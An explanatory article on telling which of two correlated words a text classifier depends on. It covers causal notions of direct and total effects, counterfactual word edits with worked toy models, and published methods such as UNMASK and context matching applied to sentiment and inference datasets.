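# Which of two correlated words does a text classifier use? Direct reliance and indirect effects

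## What does it mean to say that a classifier uses a word?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label, or a probability for each possible label. Classifiers are typically used for tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative ones or picking out abusive comments. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a collection of texts that people have already labelled. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, it is often unclear which words the outputs depend on. This is hardest to work out when two words tend to appear together. Suppose that reviews naming Steven Spielberg are mostly favourable and mostly contain the word "superb". A classifier that gives these reviews a high probability of being positive could depend on the name, the adjective or both, and its outputs on ordinary reviews may look much the same in each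 case.

In the simplest text classifiers, each word has a coefficient that one can read. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes one that counts how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in a sentence, multiplies each count by a coefficient learned in training, and adds up the results. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then turns the sum s into a probability between 0 and 1. When Wang and Culotta trained such a classifier on sentences from movie reviews, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" got large positive coefficients, and so did "spielberg". The name "seagal" (Steven Seagal, an actor in martial-arts films) got a more negative coefficient than "failure". Neural networks such as BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classification, have no such list of coefficients. A word's effect on the output depends on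 the words around it, so finding out which word matters takes an experiment.

### Where the correlations come from

Spielberg's name got its coefficient because many of his films have good reviews, although the name itself does not express approval. Such associations arise from who writes, what they write about and which texts end up in the collection. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two mechanisms. The first is a common cause. If book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and readers also give book reviews more "helpful" votes, then praise and helpfulness are correlated although neither causes the other. The second is selection. Suppose a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre and score are then associated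 in the training set, whatever their relation outside it.

Two words can also be correlated because they share a common cause. A writer who loved a film is more likely to call it superb and may also be more likely to name its director, though neither word influences the other.

A small bias in how texts are collected is enough to correlate a word with the label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models a person who collects reviews from a balanced pool, in which half the texts containing "amazing" are positive. Each time the person draws a negative text containing the word, they reject it with probability r and draw again. Among the collected texts with "amazing", the positive share is then 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds at r = 0.5. Collecting more data from the same person makes this bias easier to detect but does not reduce it.

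Gardner and colleagues then looked for such traces in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. They found many more words with a detectable tie to a label than earlier work had suggested, including bland words such as "for", "to" and "there". Together, such ties can help a classifier predict the label without seeing the premise. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small neural classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI. It reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label and 89.4% with both sentences.

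### Predicting, bearing on and depending

A classifier uses a word if its output *depends on* that word. This is a fact about the program, whatever texts people go on to write. It is easy to confuse with two other claims. One is that the word *predicts* the label, which means that in a collection of texts, the label is more common where the word is present than where it is absent. The other is that the word *bears on* the label, which is a fact about language and means that the right label would have been different if the writer had put something else there.

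A word can help predict a sentence's sentiment even if changing the word wouldn't change the sentiment. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with a toy grammar for sentences like "the pizza was amazing". The grammar generates praise for pizza and complaints about sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and complaints about pizza and praise for sushi with probability (1 − α)/4 each. Unless α is zero, the dish helps predict the sentiment, but swapping pizza for sushi in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment. Conversely, suppose writers use a negated verb half the time, whether their verdict is good or bad, so that "wasn't disappointing" is as common in praise as "was delicious". Then neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" predicts the sentiment on its own, yet changing either one can reverse it.

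In MNLI, another inference dataset, the word "never" goes with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning that the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high with the word as without it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that this correlation alone does not show whether a BERT model trained on MNLI relies on the word. They selected ten surface patterns that predict a label in MNLI and had a language model edit each pattern out of sample texts while keeping the meaning. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of the associated label for nine of the ten patterns on BERT, but for only six on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Both networks were trained on the same data, so no statistic of the dataset could have revealed this difference. The edits sometimes removed several patterns at once, so these counts are, if anything, too high. One pattern,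 "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10.01, yet removing it did not lower the label's probability on either network.

A word's correlation with a label is a better guide to how a classifier treats groups of words than to how it treats any single word. Gardner and colleagues fed isolated words to an ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) trained on SNLI. On average, the model gave a label a higher probability when the word was strongly correlated with that label than when it was weakly correlated, by between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points depending on the label. This is evidence that the model depends on individual words, but it shows little about "never" in particular.

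A classifier's dependence on a word does not prove that the word is relevant either. *Feature salience* (2026) explains that a model can exploit an association equally well whether the feature causes the outcome, the outcome causes the feature or something else causes both. Ordinary training rewards a good fit, which all three kinds of association can provide. The word "causal" is also ambiguous. In *FADO* (2026), "causal attribution" means finding the features that change the outcome in the world, rather than those a model uses for its predictions. However, someone who asks what causes a classifier's *output* is asking about the model.

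### "Titanic" and "not"

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort word–label associations by how they arise. Some come from a common cause. For example, if search engines tend to return positive reviews for famous films, "Titanic" will be correlated with the positive label, even though replacing it with another title would not change a review's label. Others arise because the word itself affects the label, as "not" does when it reverses the meaning of an adjective.

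Two probabilities distinguish words like "Titanic" from words like "not". The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced this one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the word into a text that lacks it, and has a different label, would produce the label. Both are low for "Titanic" in film reviews. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise saying that the differential compounds to a hefty sum, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But many sentences contain "not" and contradict nothing. Both probabilities are averages over contexts, so there are exceptions. In a review that says a film is as good as Titanic, the title does affect the verdict, and the same would hold for Spielberg's name in a comparison.

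A single word can have both kinds of association. Crowdworkers asked to write a sentence that contradicts a premise often just negate the premise, so "not" correlates with contradiction partly because of its meaning and partly because of how the crowdworkers did the task.

Researchers disagree about how a classifier should use individual words. Gardner and colleagues regard every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious in language understanding, even for a word like "amazing", because a competent reader would not judge a review by one word. Joshi and colleagues answer that even an ideal reader has to rely on "not". Both sides, though, object to a classifier that relies on one word and ignores the rest. Eisenstein doubts that "spurious" can be usefully defined without knowledge of the particular task. Whether a classifier depends on a word can have a definite answer even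 while people disagree about whether it should.

### Four classifiers that mostly agree

A small invented example makes the difficulty exact. Let A be 1 if a review contains "Spielberg" and 0 if it does not, and let B be the same for "superb". Both words are present in 40% of reviews and neither in another 40%; 10% have only "Spielberg" and 10% only "superb". Each word thus occurs in half of all reviews, and four fifths of the reviews with one word also have the other. (These are the proportions of Eisenstein's grammar with α = 0.6.) Four classifiers, M1 to M4, compute the probability of "positive" by different rules:

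| Review contains | Share of reviews | M1 = 0.2 + 0.6B | M2 = 0.2 + 0.6A | M3 = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.3B | M4 = 0.2 + 0.6 max(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both words | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| neither word | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| only "Spielberg" | 10% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| only "superb" | 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

M1 depends only on the adjective and M2 only on the name. M3 adds a contribution from each word, and M4 depends on whether at least one of them is present. When a review contains both words or neither (A = B), all four models give the same output, either 0.8 or 0.2. This is true of about 800 reviews in a sample of 1,000. The models differ only on the mismatch cases, the reviews that contain one word without the other. M1 and M4 differ on only one review in ten.

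They would matter more if the mix of reviews changed. Wang and Culotta mention the possibility of a bad new Spielberg film, whose reviews would name him without praising him. M2 would still give those reviews 0.8.

Averages over existing reviews can also be misleading. M1 has no term for "Spielberg", yet its mean output is 0.68 on reviews with the name and 0.32 on reviews without it, because "superb" appears in 80% of the reviews with the name and 20% of those without it.

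### Observing a word and setting it

The gap between 0.68 and 0.32 comes from observing which reviews happen to contain the name. In an intervention, somebody instead adds or removes the name, regardless of the review's original text. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two. If E denotes the average, E[output | A = 1] is the mean output on reviews that already contain "Spielberg", and E[output | do(A = 1)] is the mean output after someone has made sure that every review contains it.

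Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain why the numbers differ. When a common cause links several inputs, observing the value of one changes the likely values of the others, whereas setting it by hand breaks that link and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. For M1 the observed average is 0.68, but the average is 0.5 under both do(A = 1) and do(A = 0), because "superb" is still present in half the reviews. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, reserves the term "causal feature effect" for the result of an intervention. It identifies confusing such effects with associations as a major source of misinterpretation.

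We also have to specify what is being set. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs given to the algorithm. The two normally have the same values, so they are easy to confuse. In a review, the true feature is what the writer chose to say, and the input is the word the classifier receives. Typing "Spielberg" into a finished review changes the input but leaves the writer's opinion of the film and every other word the same. If the writer had set out to review a Spielberg film, much of the text might have been different.

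*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) bases its method on the same distinction. In its example, a model predicts from job experience and zip code, and zip code is associated with ethnicity. The model does not use ethnicity directly, so ethnicity is irrelevant by measures of direct importance. It is still relevant by measures of associative importance, because zip code carries information about ethnicity into the prediction. Both results are correct, but someone checking the model's formula would want the direct measure, while someone worried about discrimination would need the associative one.

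As Janzing and colleagues note, interventions on the slots require us to know only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. We don't need to know whether the text determines the label or the writer had the label in mind and wrote accordingly, a question that Eisenstein calls somewhat vexed. Interventions on the writer's choice require more knowledge, because their results depend on how people write.

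### Direct, indirect and total effects

The *direct effect* of a word, or the classifier's *direct reliance* on it, is the change in the output when that word changes and every other word stays fixed. The *total effect* is the change in the output when the word changes and the rest of the text changes as the writing process would change it. The *indirect effect* is the part of the total effect that occurs because changing the word changes other words.

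*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates these terms with a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect is how much it helps the population given people's actual aspirin habits. To decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during the treatment, doctors need to know the drug's direct effect both with aspirin and without it. The two direct effects can differ in nonlinear systems, as they do in M4, where adding "Spielberg" raises the output only if "superb" is absent. Indirect effects are harder to isolate. Holding aspirin use fixed leaves only the drug's direct path, but no variable can be held fixed to leave only the path through aspirin.

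M1's formula shows that its direct reliance on "Spielberg" is zero, but the word's total effect also depends on how writers choose their words. If a writer's opinion of the film prompts both words, and naming the director has no influence on the choice of adjective, the total effect is also zero. If mentioning a famous director leads writers to choose grander adjectives, "superb" is a mediator, a word through which "Spielberg" influences the output, and the total effect is positive. The shares of 40, 40, 10 and 10% are consistent with both cases. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues (2020) criticize explanation methods, even those built on causal intuitions, for usually ignoring the possibility that changing one input changes another.

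Which effect matters depends on what we want to know. If a film studio could raise a review's score by adding the director's name to it, the classifier relies directly on that name. The total effect matters if we want to know whether a film's reviews would have scored higher had Spielberg directed it, and estimating that effect requires some account of what the reviewers would have written.

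## How can changing one word at a time show which word is used?

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on a word is to delete it and run the classifier again. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) gives the usual formula for this method, called leave-one-out. If f(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to label y for the text x, and x₋ᵢ is the same text without its ith word, the importance of that word is f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ). A review of 20 words takes 21 runs of the classifier. The method works well when words contribute separately, but it can miss both words in a pair if the classifier needs only one of them.

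### Four versions of one review

Take a review that contains both "Spielberg" and "superb". From it we make a version without the adjective, a version without the name and a version without either, leaving every other word alone. Each of the two words is either present or absent, so experimenters call this a two-by-two design. Mismatch cases make up only a fifth of the reviews in the invented collection, but here nobody has to look for them, because any review with both words yields one of each kind. If f(A, B) is the output for each version, the four models give:

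| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words, f(1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only "Spielberg", f(1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Only "superb", f(0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Neither word, f(0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drop after deleting "Spielberg" from the full review | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drop after deleting "superb" from the full review | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
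| Rise after adding "Spielberg" to the version with neither | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rise after adding "superb" to the version with neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For M1, M2 and M3, a researcher could use the two deletions to find the coefficients without seeing the models' formulas. For M4, both deletions give 0, although the model's output depends only on these two words.

### Why a common cause cannot bias the comparison

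A reviewer's love of the film may be why both words are in her review, but it is the same for two versions of that review, so it cannot explain a difference in the classifier's output between them.

The causal diagram in Janzing and colleagues makes the reason explicit. The common cause influences the inputs, and the inputs determine the output, so the common cause can reach the output only through the words. Once we fix all the words but one, only that word can make a difference. We don't need to measure the common cause or even know what it is. (This does assume that the edit really leaves the rest of the text intact, which is harder to guarantee when a language model rewrites the sentence.)

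We can run a language model on the same input as often as we like and test a different possible cause each time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to having a time machine. Medical researchers can rarely do the same, because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it on the same occasion.

The correlation between the words still affects averages over many reviews, because it determines how often each kind of comparison comes up. If we delete "Spielberg" from every review that has it, M4's output doesn't change in the four fifths that also contain "superb" and drops by 0.6 in the rest, for an average drop of 0.12. If we add the name to every review that lacks it, M4's output rises by 0.48 on average, because four fifths of those reviews also lack "superb". The two figures average the same direct effects over different reviews, so neither is biased.

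Averaging can also hide the difference between models. Across the whole collection, switching either "Spielberg" or "superb" from absent to present raises the mean output by 0.3 for both M3 and M4. M3's output rises by 0.3 every time, while M4's rises by 0.6 half the time and otherwise stays the same. So the four cells are worth reporting separately before averaging.

### When either word is enough

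A model that returned 0.8 for every text would produce the same two zeros as M4 when each word is deleted on its own. Single deletions cannot distinguish the two models because they use only three of the four cells. The fourth cell, with both words deleted, distinguishes them because M4's output falls to 0.2 while the constant model's stays at 0.8.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither rock broke the bottle, which is hard to accept. Mueller discusses experiments that switch off parts of a neural network one at a time,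 but the argument also applies to words, which are also simultaneous causes of one output.

The interaction term measures how far the two words are from contributing separately:

I = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

This is the effect of "Spielberg" when "superb" is present, minus its effect when "superb" is absent. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, picture the four outputs as heights above the corners of a rectangle. The term is zero if a flat plane passes through all four points. For two words that are each either present or absent, this happens only when the output is a sum of one contribution from each word. M1, M2 and M3 have I = 0. For M4, I = 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6.

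The sign of the term does not show whether a pair of words raises or lowers the output. "Spielberg" and "superb" both raise M4's output, but the term is negative because the second word adds less than the first. Tsang and colleagues point out that the term is positive for a pair of redundant *negative* words, such as "bad" and "awful", even though the pair does not make a review sound better. To find out which way a pair pushes the output, they compare a text containing only the pair with a blank one. In the toy example this amounts to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), which is +0.6 for M4. A positive term can also mean that the classifier needs both words. If a model returned 0.8 only when both were present and 0.2 otherwise, deleting either one would lower the output by 0.6, and the two drops would add up to twice the total change.

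Adding words is as informative as deleting them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network much like M4. The network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. If we vary only X, A and B agree, so an explanation that mentions only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that mentions only B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these two are equally simple. But if we force A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only B gets wrong. The same intervention on B rules out the explanation with only A. Mueller similarly recommends that researchers experimenting on networks switch a component on where it is inactive as well as off where it is active.

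Deleting a word tests whether it is necessary for the output, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. (Joshi and colleagues ask the same two questions about the correct label rather than the output.) *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) estimates both for mentions of women and Muslims in hateful sentences, using six BERT classifiers trained on three datasets. It proposes that high sufficiency indicates that a classifier is over-sensitive to the identity term, and that low necessity indicates that it relies too little on the term and too much on the context. The second inference fails for M4. Deleting "Spielberg" from the full review has no effect, so the name has low necessity, yet M4 relies on it just as much as on "superb". Low necessity is therefore evidence of weak reliance only if sufficiency is also low.

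### How common is redundancy?

Mueller was unsure how often real language models behave like M4. Earlier work had shown that trained networks contain a lot of redundancy, but in 2024 he knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model of components that have the same effect whether some or all of them are active. He thought causes would more often add up, as in M3, where single deletions find each of them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) has since tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations of the same answer were common when the model's confidence in the answer was low and less common when it was high. These results are about neurons and may not hold for words.

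The simplest redundancy in a text is a repeated word. If a review names Spielberg twice, deleting one mention leaves the other in place. *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics* (2024), a study of dialect classification, notes this flaw in an earlier leave-one-out method and instead deletes all occurrences of a word at once. This still leaves any synonyms in place.

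*Double Trouble* (2021) reports that deleting a single word lowered classifiers' accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points on three datasets. The drop could be small because texts usually contain several words that point to the same label, or because most words are unimportant, so it doesn't measure redundancy. Either way, a small effect from deleting one word is to be expected.

Some apparent redundancy comes from the scale on which we measure the output. A logistic classifier can produce the same four outputs as M3 by multiplying the odds of "positive" by 4 for each word, from 1:4 with neither word to 1:1 with one and 4:1 with both. If the review also contains three other words of praise with the same effect, the odds are 256:1 with both words and 64:1 without "Spielberg", so deleting the name lowers the probability from 0.996 to 0.985. The drop is now about 0.01 instead of 0.3, although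 the name still multiplies the odds by 4. The interaction term is now about −0.03 on the probability scale but zero on the log-odds scale. Tsang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the classifier's score before it is converted to a probability. The two words in M4, however, are redundant on either scale.

The number of cells doubles with each added word, so a 20-word review has 2²⁰, a little over a million, and Mueller accepts that testing every combination is infeasible. One compromise is to leave a deleted word out and test the others again. This works for M4, but it assigns the whole effect to whichever word we delete last. Tsang and colleagues instead test every pair of words (190 in a 20-word review), both in the original text and with every other word blanked out. Blanking out the other words can reveal that a pair matters even when the original text contains a third word that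 would have the same effect. This method may still miss combinations that matter only when some of the other words are present and others are absent, which they assume is unlikely.

### UNMASK: removing patterns from real texts

For a real dataset, researchers also have to choose which words or patterns to test. Ravuru and Srivastava automate this step in UNMASK. For MNLI, they showed the language model GPT-4o small batches from a sample of 5,000 examples, without labels, and asked it for surface patterns that recur but are not needed for the task. Each proposal had to include a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One test returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words. The model made 625 proposals, and 172 remained after Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code. They then looked for patterns associated with a label at an odds ratio of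 at least 1.5, checked that the association held in a separate part of the sample, and selected the ten that scored best on a combination of strength, precision and frequency.

To find out whether a classifier uses these patterns, they first screen each pattern on examples that contain it but whose true label is not the one associated with it, such as a hypothesis that contains "not" but follows from the premise. If the classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction" more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern, the pattern passes. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

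However, the screen compares different texts, so a correlated word can still affect its result. A negative review that names Spielberg may call his camerawork "superb", and M1 would then give the review a high output because of "superb". Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this weakness and use the screen only to choose which patterns to put through the more demanding test.

In that test, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The line of code checks that the pattern is gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without access to the original, and GPT-4o rewrites the example again if the labels differ. Ravuru and Srivastava count a classifier as relying on the pattern if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test,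 which compares each text with its own rewrite. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites from MNLI and a second dataset and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 had lost the pattern.

The mean changes below, in percentage points, are averages over three training runs and appear to be those for BERT:

| Pattern removed | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean change | Reliance confirmed on |
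|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by premise and hypothesis | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| More than 50% word overlap | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| More than 40% overlap, by a stricter measure | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one of the sentences | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
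| Any of 21 negation words in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning in the two sentences | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT only |
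| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The three patterns confirmed only for BERT changed RoBERTa's probability by less than 3 points, with confidence intervals that included zero. Someone who relied on the screen alone would have attributed four patterns to RoBERTa that the rewrites did not confirm. Three of the nine patterns confirmed for BERT are variants of word overlap and most of the others involve negation, so they are not nine separate discoveries.

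The pattern in the last row has the highest odds ratio, but the test did not confirm it on either network. This is only weak evidence that BERT does not use the pattern. The mean change of −7.4 points is about as large as for several confirmed patterns, and with only 27 pairs, the test had roughly a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed on BERT, even at the more lenient 5% level.

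Ravuru and Srivastava give an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never", but in their tables that figure is for the whole list of 21 negation words. The rewrites show that BERT and RoBERTa both respond when all the listed negations are removed from a hypothesis, but not how much of the response is due to "never".

### Several patterns removed together

One of the published rewrites concerns temples in Nepal. In the original hypothesis, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, "because no one knows this ...". In the rewrite, they "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown", and the premise no longer contains the word "all". This edit removes four of the ten patterns and counts as a test of each of the four. When several patterns occur in the same example, UNMASK's default instruction is to remove them all together.

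In the toy example, joint removal compares f(1, 1) with f(0, 0). The difference is 0.6 for M1, M2, M3 and M4, so at least one of the two words matters in each model, but we can't tell which from this comparison. If we credited the result to each word, we would wrongly conclude that M1 relies on "Spielberg". The nine and six patterns counted for MNLI all come from rewrites of this kind.

Ravuru and Srivastava say that the measured change is therefore an upper bound on what any single pattern contributes. This is right if all the patterns that disappear together push the output in the same direction, but a pattern pushing the other way would offset part of the effect. The bound also requires that the rewrite leave no substitute for the words it removes. The Nepal example contains "cannot", which is not on the list of 21 negations, although "can't" is. If a classifier treats "cannot" like "not",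 its output would hardly change after this edit, however much it relied on negation.

They ran a stricter version of the test on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In this version, the rewrite removes one pattern and preserves the others. Under joint removal, all ten patterns found in the dataset had passed on both networks, and the probability of "toxic" had fallen by 24.3 to 66.8 points on BERT. Nine still passed the stricter test on BERT, which is much better evidence of direct reliance because the other known patterns were still in the text.

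The pattern that failed was the presence of interjections or exclamatory words. Joint removal had attributed 24.3 points to it, but removing it alone produced no significant change (p = 0.068). Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that interjections contribute in combination with other patterns but are not enough to shift the output by themselves. The same results could also come from a pattern that the classifier does not use, like "Spielberg" in M1, or from one that is sufficient by itself, like "Spielberg" in M4. In both models, removing both words causes a drop of 0.6 and removing only the name causes none. There may also be a smaller effect that the test was too weak to detect. Deciding between these explanations would require testing comments from which everything except the interjection has been removed, which corresponds to the cell with only one word in the two-by-two table.

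### The null result on sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to BERT classifiers trained on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The patterns it found were lists of sentiment words. For IMDB, for example, the presence of "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful" had an odds ratio of 5.26 for a positive label. Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test, and the test confirmed none of them. The mean changes were 0.26 and 0.67 percentage points, though each figure comes from a single training run.

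Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this result. They think sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures, unlike word overlap or negation in MNLI, so a test for shortcuts should not flag them. That is a reason to call the words legitimate evidence, but UNMASK's test is supposed to detect dependence, legitimate or not. If BERT treated "superb" as evidence of praise, deleting it should lower the output at least a little. They also suggest that the classifiers have learned to ignore these correlations, which would be odd for a sentiment classifier.

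Redundancy seems a more likely explanation. A rewrite counts only if it keeps the correct label, so a positive review that loses "superb" must still express praise in some other way. IMDB reviews average 231 words, which leaves plenty of room for other praise. The test therefore removes one sign of approval from a text that keeps others. In that situation M4 returns a zero, as does a logistic classifier whose output is already close to 1.

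A two-by-two test would also include a version that keeps "superb" but removes the other praise, and a version with no praise at all. UNMASK would reject such texts because their correct label might well change. That restriction makes sense when searching for patterns that a classifier *shouldn't* use. If we only want to know whether the output depends on "superb", the correct label of the edited text doesn't matter.

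## Can the answer be found by comparing existing texts?

Sometimes a researcher cannot edit a text and run the classifier again. A company may publish its classifier's outputs but not the program, or the outcome may be a label that a person gave once. The researcher can then only compare texts that contain a word with texts that do not. For the invented reviews, the simplest comparison is misleading because M1's mean output differs by 0.36 between reviews with and without "Spielberg", even though M1 does not use that name.

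| Difference in mean output | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without "Spielberg", all reviews | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| With and without "superb", all reviews | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| With and without "Spielberg", only reviews with "superb" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| With and without "Spielberg", only reviews without "superb" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The comparison across all reviews gives 0.48 for either word in both M3 and M4, so it cannot distinguish the two models. It also overstates their average direct reliance on each word, which is 0.3.

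The last two rows compare only reviews with the same value of B. M1's figure for "Spielberg" falls to 0, and M3 and M4 now differ. These rows contain the same information as the two-by-two design, except that the four cells come from different reviews instead of four versions of one review. This doesn't affect the result here because the four models ignore every other word. Real reviews differ in many other ways, any of which could distort the comparison.

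### Where the 0.36 comes from

Since M1's output is 0.2 + 0.6B, its mean output can differ between two groups of reviews only if "superb" is more common in one of them:

E[output | A = 1] − E[output | A = 0] = 0.6 × (P(B = 1 | A = 1) − P(B = 1 | A = 0)) = 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36.

Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. It equals the effect of the omitted word multiplied by the difference in that word's frequency between the two groups. For M3, the true effect is 0.3 and the bias is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, for a total of 0.48. The bias can also hide an effect. A model with the output 0.5 + 0.18A − 0.3B relies on "Spielberg", but its mean output is the same with and without the name.

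We can also weight the reviews instead of splitting them into groups. Among reviews with "superb", the 80% that name Spielberg each get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the 20% that do not each get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Reviews without "superb" get a weight of 5 if they name Spielberg and 1.25 if they do not. After this weighting, "superb" is equally common with and without the name, and M1's difference is 0. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that a text contains the word, given the rest of the text. *Towards Robust Text Classification* (2024) argues that existing methods that reweight training examples to counter spurious correlations are all variants of one loss function with inverse propensity weights.

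Grouping and weighting both require *overlap*, which means that the word is sometimes present and sometimes absent in every kind of surrounding text. Without mismatch cases, no calculation could distinguish M1 from M2. If 99% of the reviews with either word also had the other, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten mismatch cases, each with a weight of 100.

If we can run the classifier, editing is usually the better choice because it supplies the missing texts. Comparisons of existing texts are most useful for human labels, because asking people to relabel thousands of altered reviews is expensive. Most published methods therefore estimate a word's effect on the *label*. Suppose people labelled the invented reviews according to M1's probabilities and the trained classifier was M2. A perfect estimate of the effect of "Spielberg" on the label would be zero, even though M2 relies only on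 that word.

### Matching sentences by their context

Wang and Culotta look for pairs of existing sentences that resemble an original and its edited version. For a sentence that contains "spielberg", they remove the name and take up to five words on either side. They use a BERT model to turn this context into a list of numbers, then find the most similar context in a sentence without the name. They subtract the human label of the match from that of the original, with positive coded as 1 and negative as −1. The word's estimated effect is the average of these differences over all sentences that contain it.

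For example, "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" is matched with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both come from positive sentences, so this pair contributes 0. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" is matched with "It's rare to see a movie that". The first comes from a positive sentence and the second from a negative one, so this pair contributes 2.

The matches control only for nearby words. If "superb" appears eight words before "spielberg", it isn't used to find a match, and the bias from the toy example can return. The result also depends on which word the matched sentence has instead. Wang and Culotta's examples include a match between "fun" and "unfunny", which exaggerates the effect of "fun" compared with leaving it out.

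A more basic problem is that a sentence may have no good match. Wang and Culotta noticed that some words with similar estimated effects differed in how closely their matches resembled the original sentences, and that genuine sentiment words tended to have closer matches. So they had two people mark strongly correlated words as genuine or spurious, and trained a second classifier to predict these marks from the estimated effect, the similarity of the matches and other features. For movie reviews, the average similarity had a coefficient of 1.3 in the second classifier, compared with 0.8 for the estimated effect.

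Wang and Culotta tested the word classifier on four datasets using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine word. Guessing gives 0.5. The scores were 0.776 for movie reviews, 0.657 for Kindle reviews, 0.823 for toxic comments and 0.686 for toxic tweets. A version trained on Kindle words correctly gave "spielberg" a high probability of being spurious in movie reviews. Many errors involved genuine words too rare to have good matches.

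These scores measure agreement with people's judgements about which words *should* matter. Wang and Culotta then experimented on the sentiment classifier itself by removing the suspect words from its vocabulary. On sentences where such a word points to the wrong label, such as a negative sentence that names Spielberg, performance improved by up to 20% for movie reviews and 30% for Kindle reviews. Where the word points to the right label, performance fell by about 20%. The classifier therefore relied on these words as a group, but the experiment does not show how much it relied on each one.

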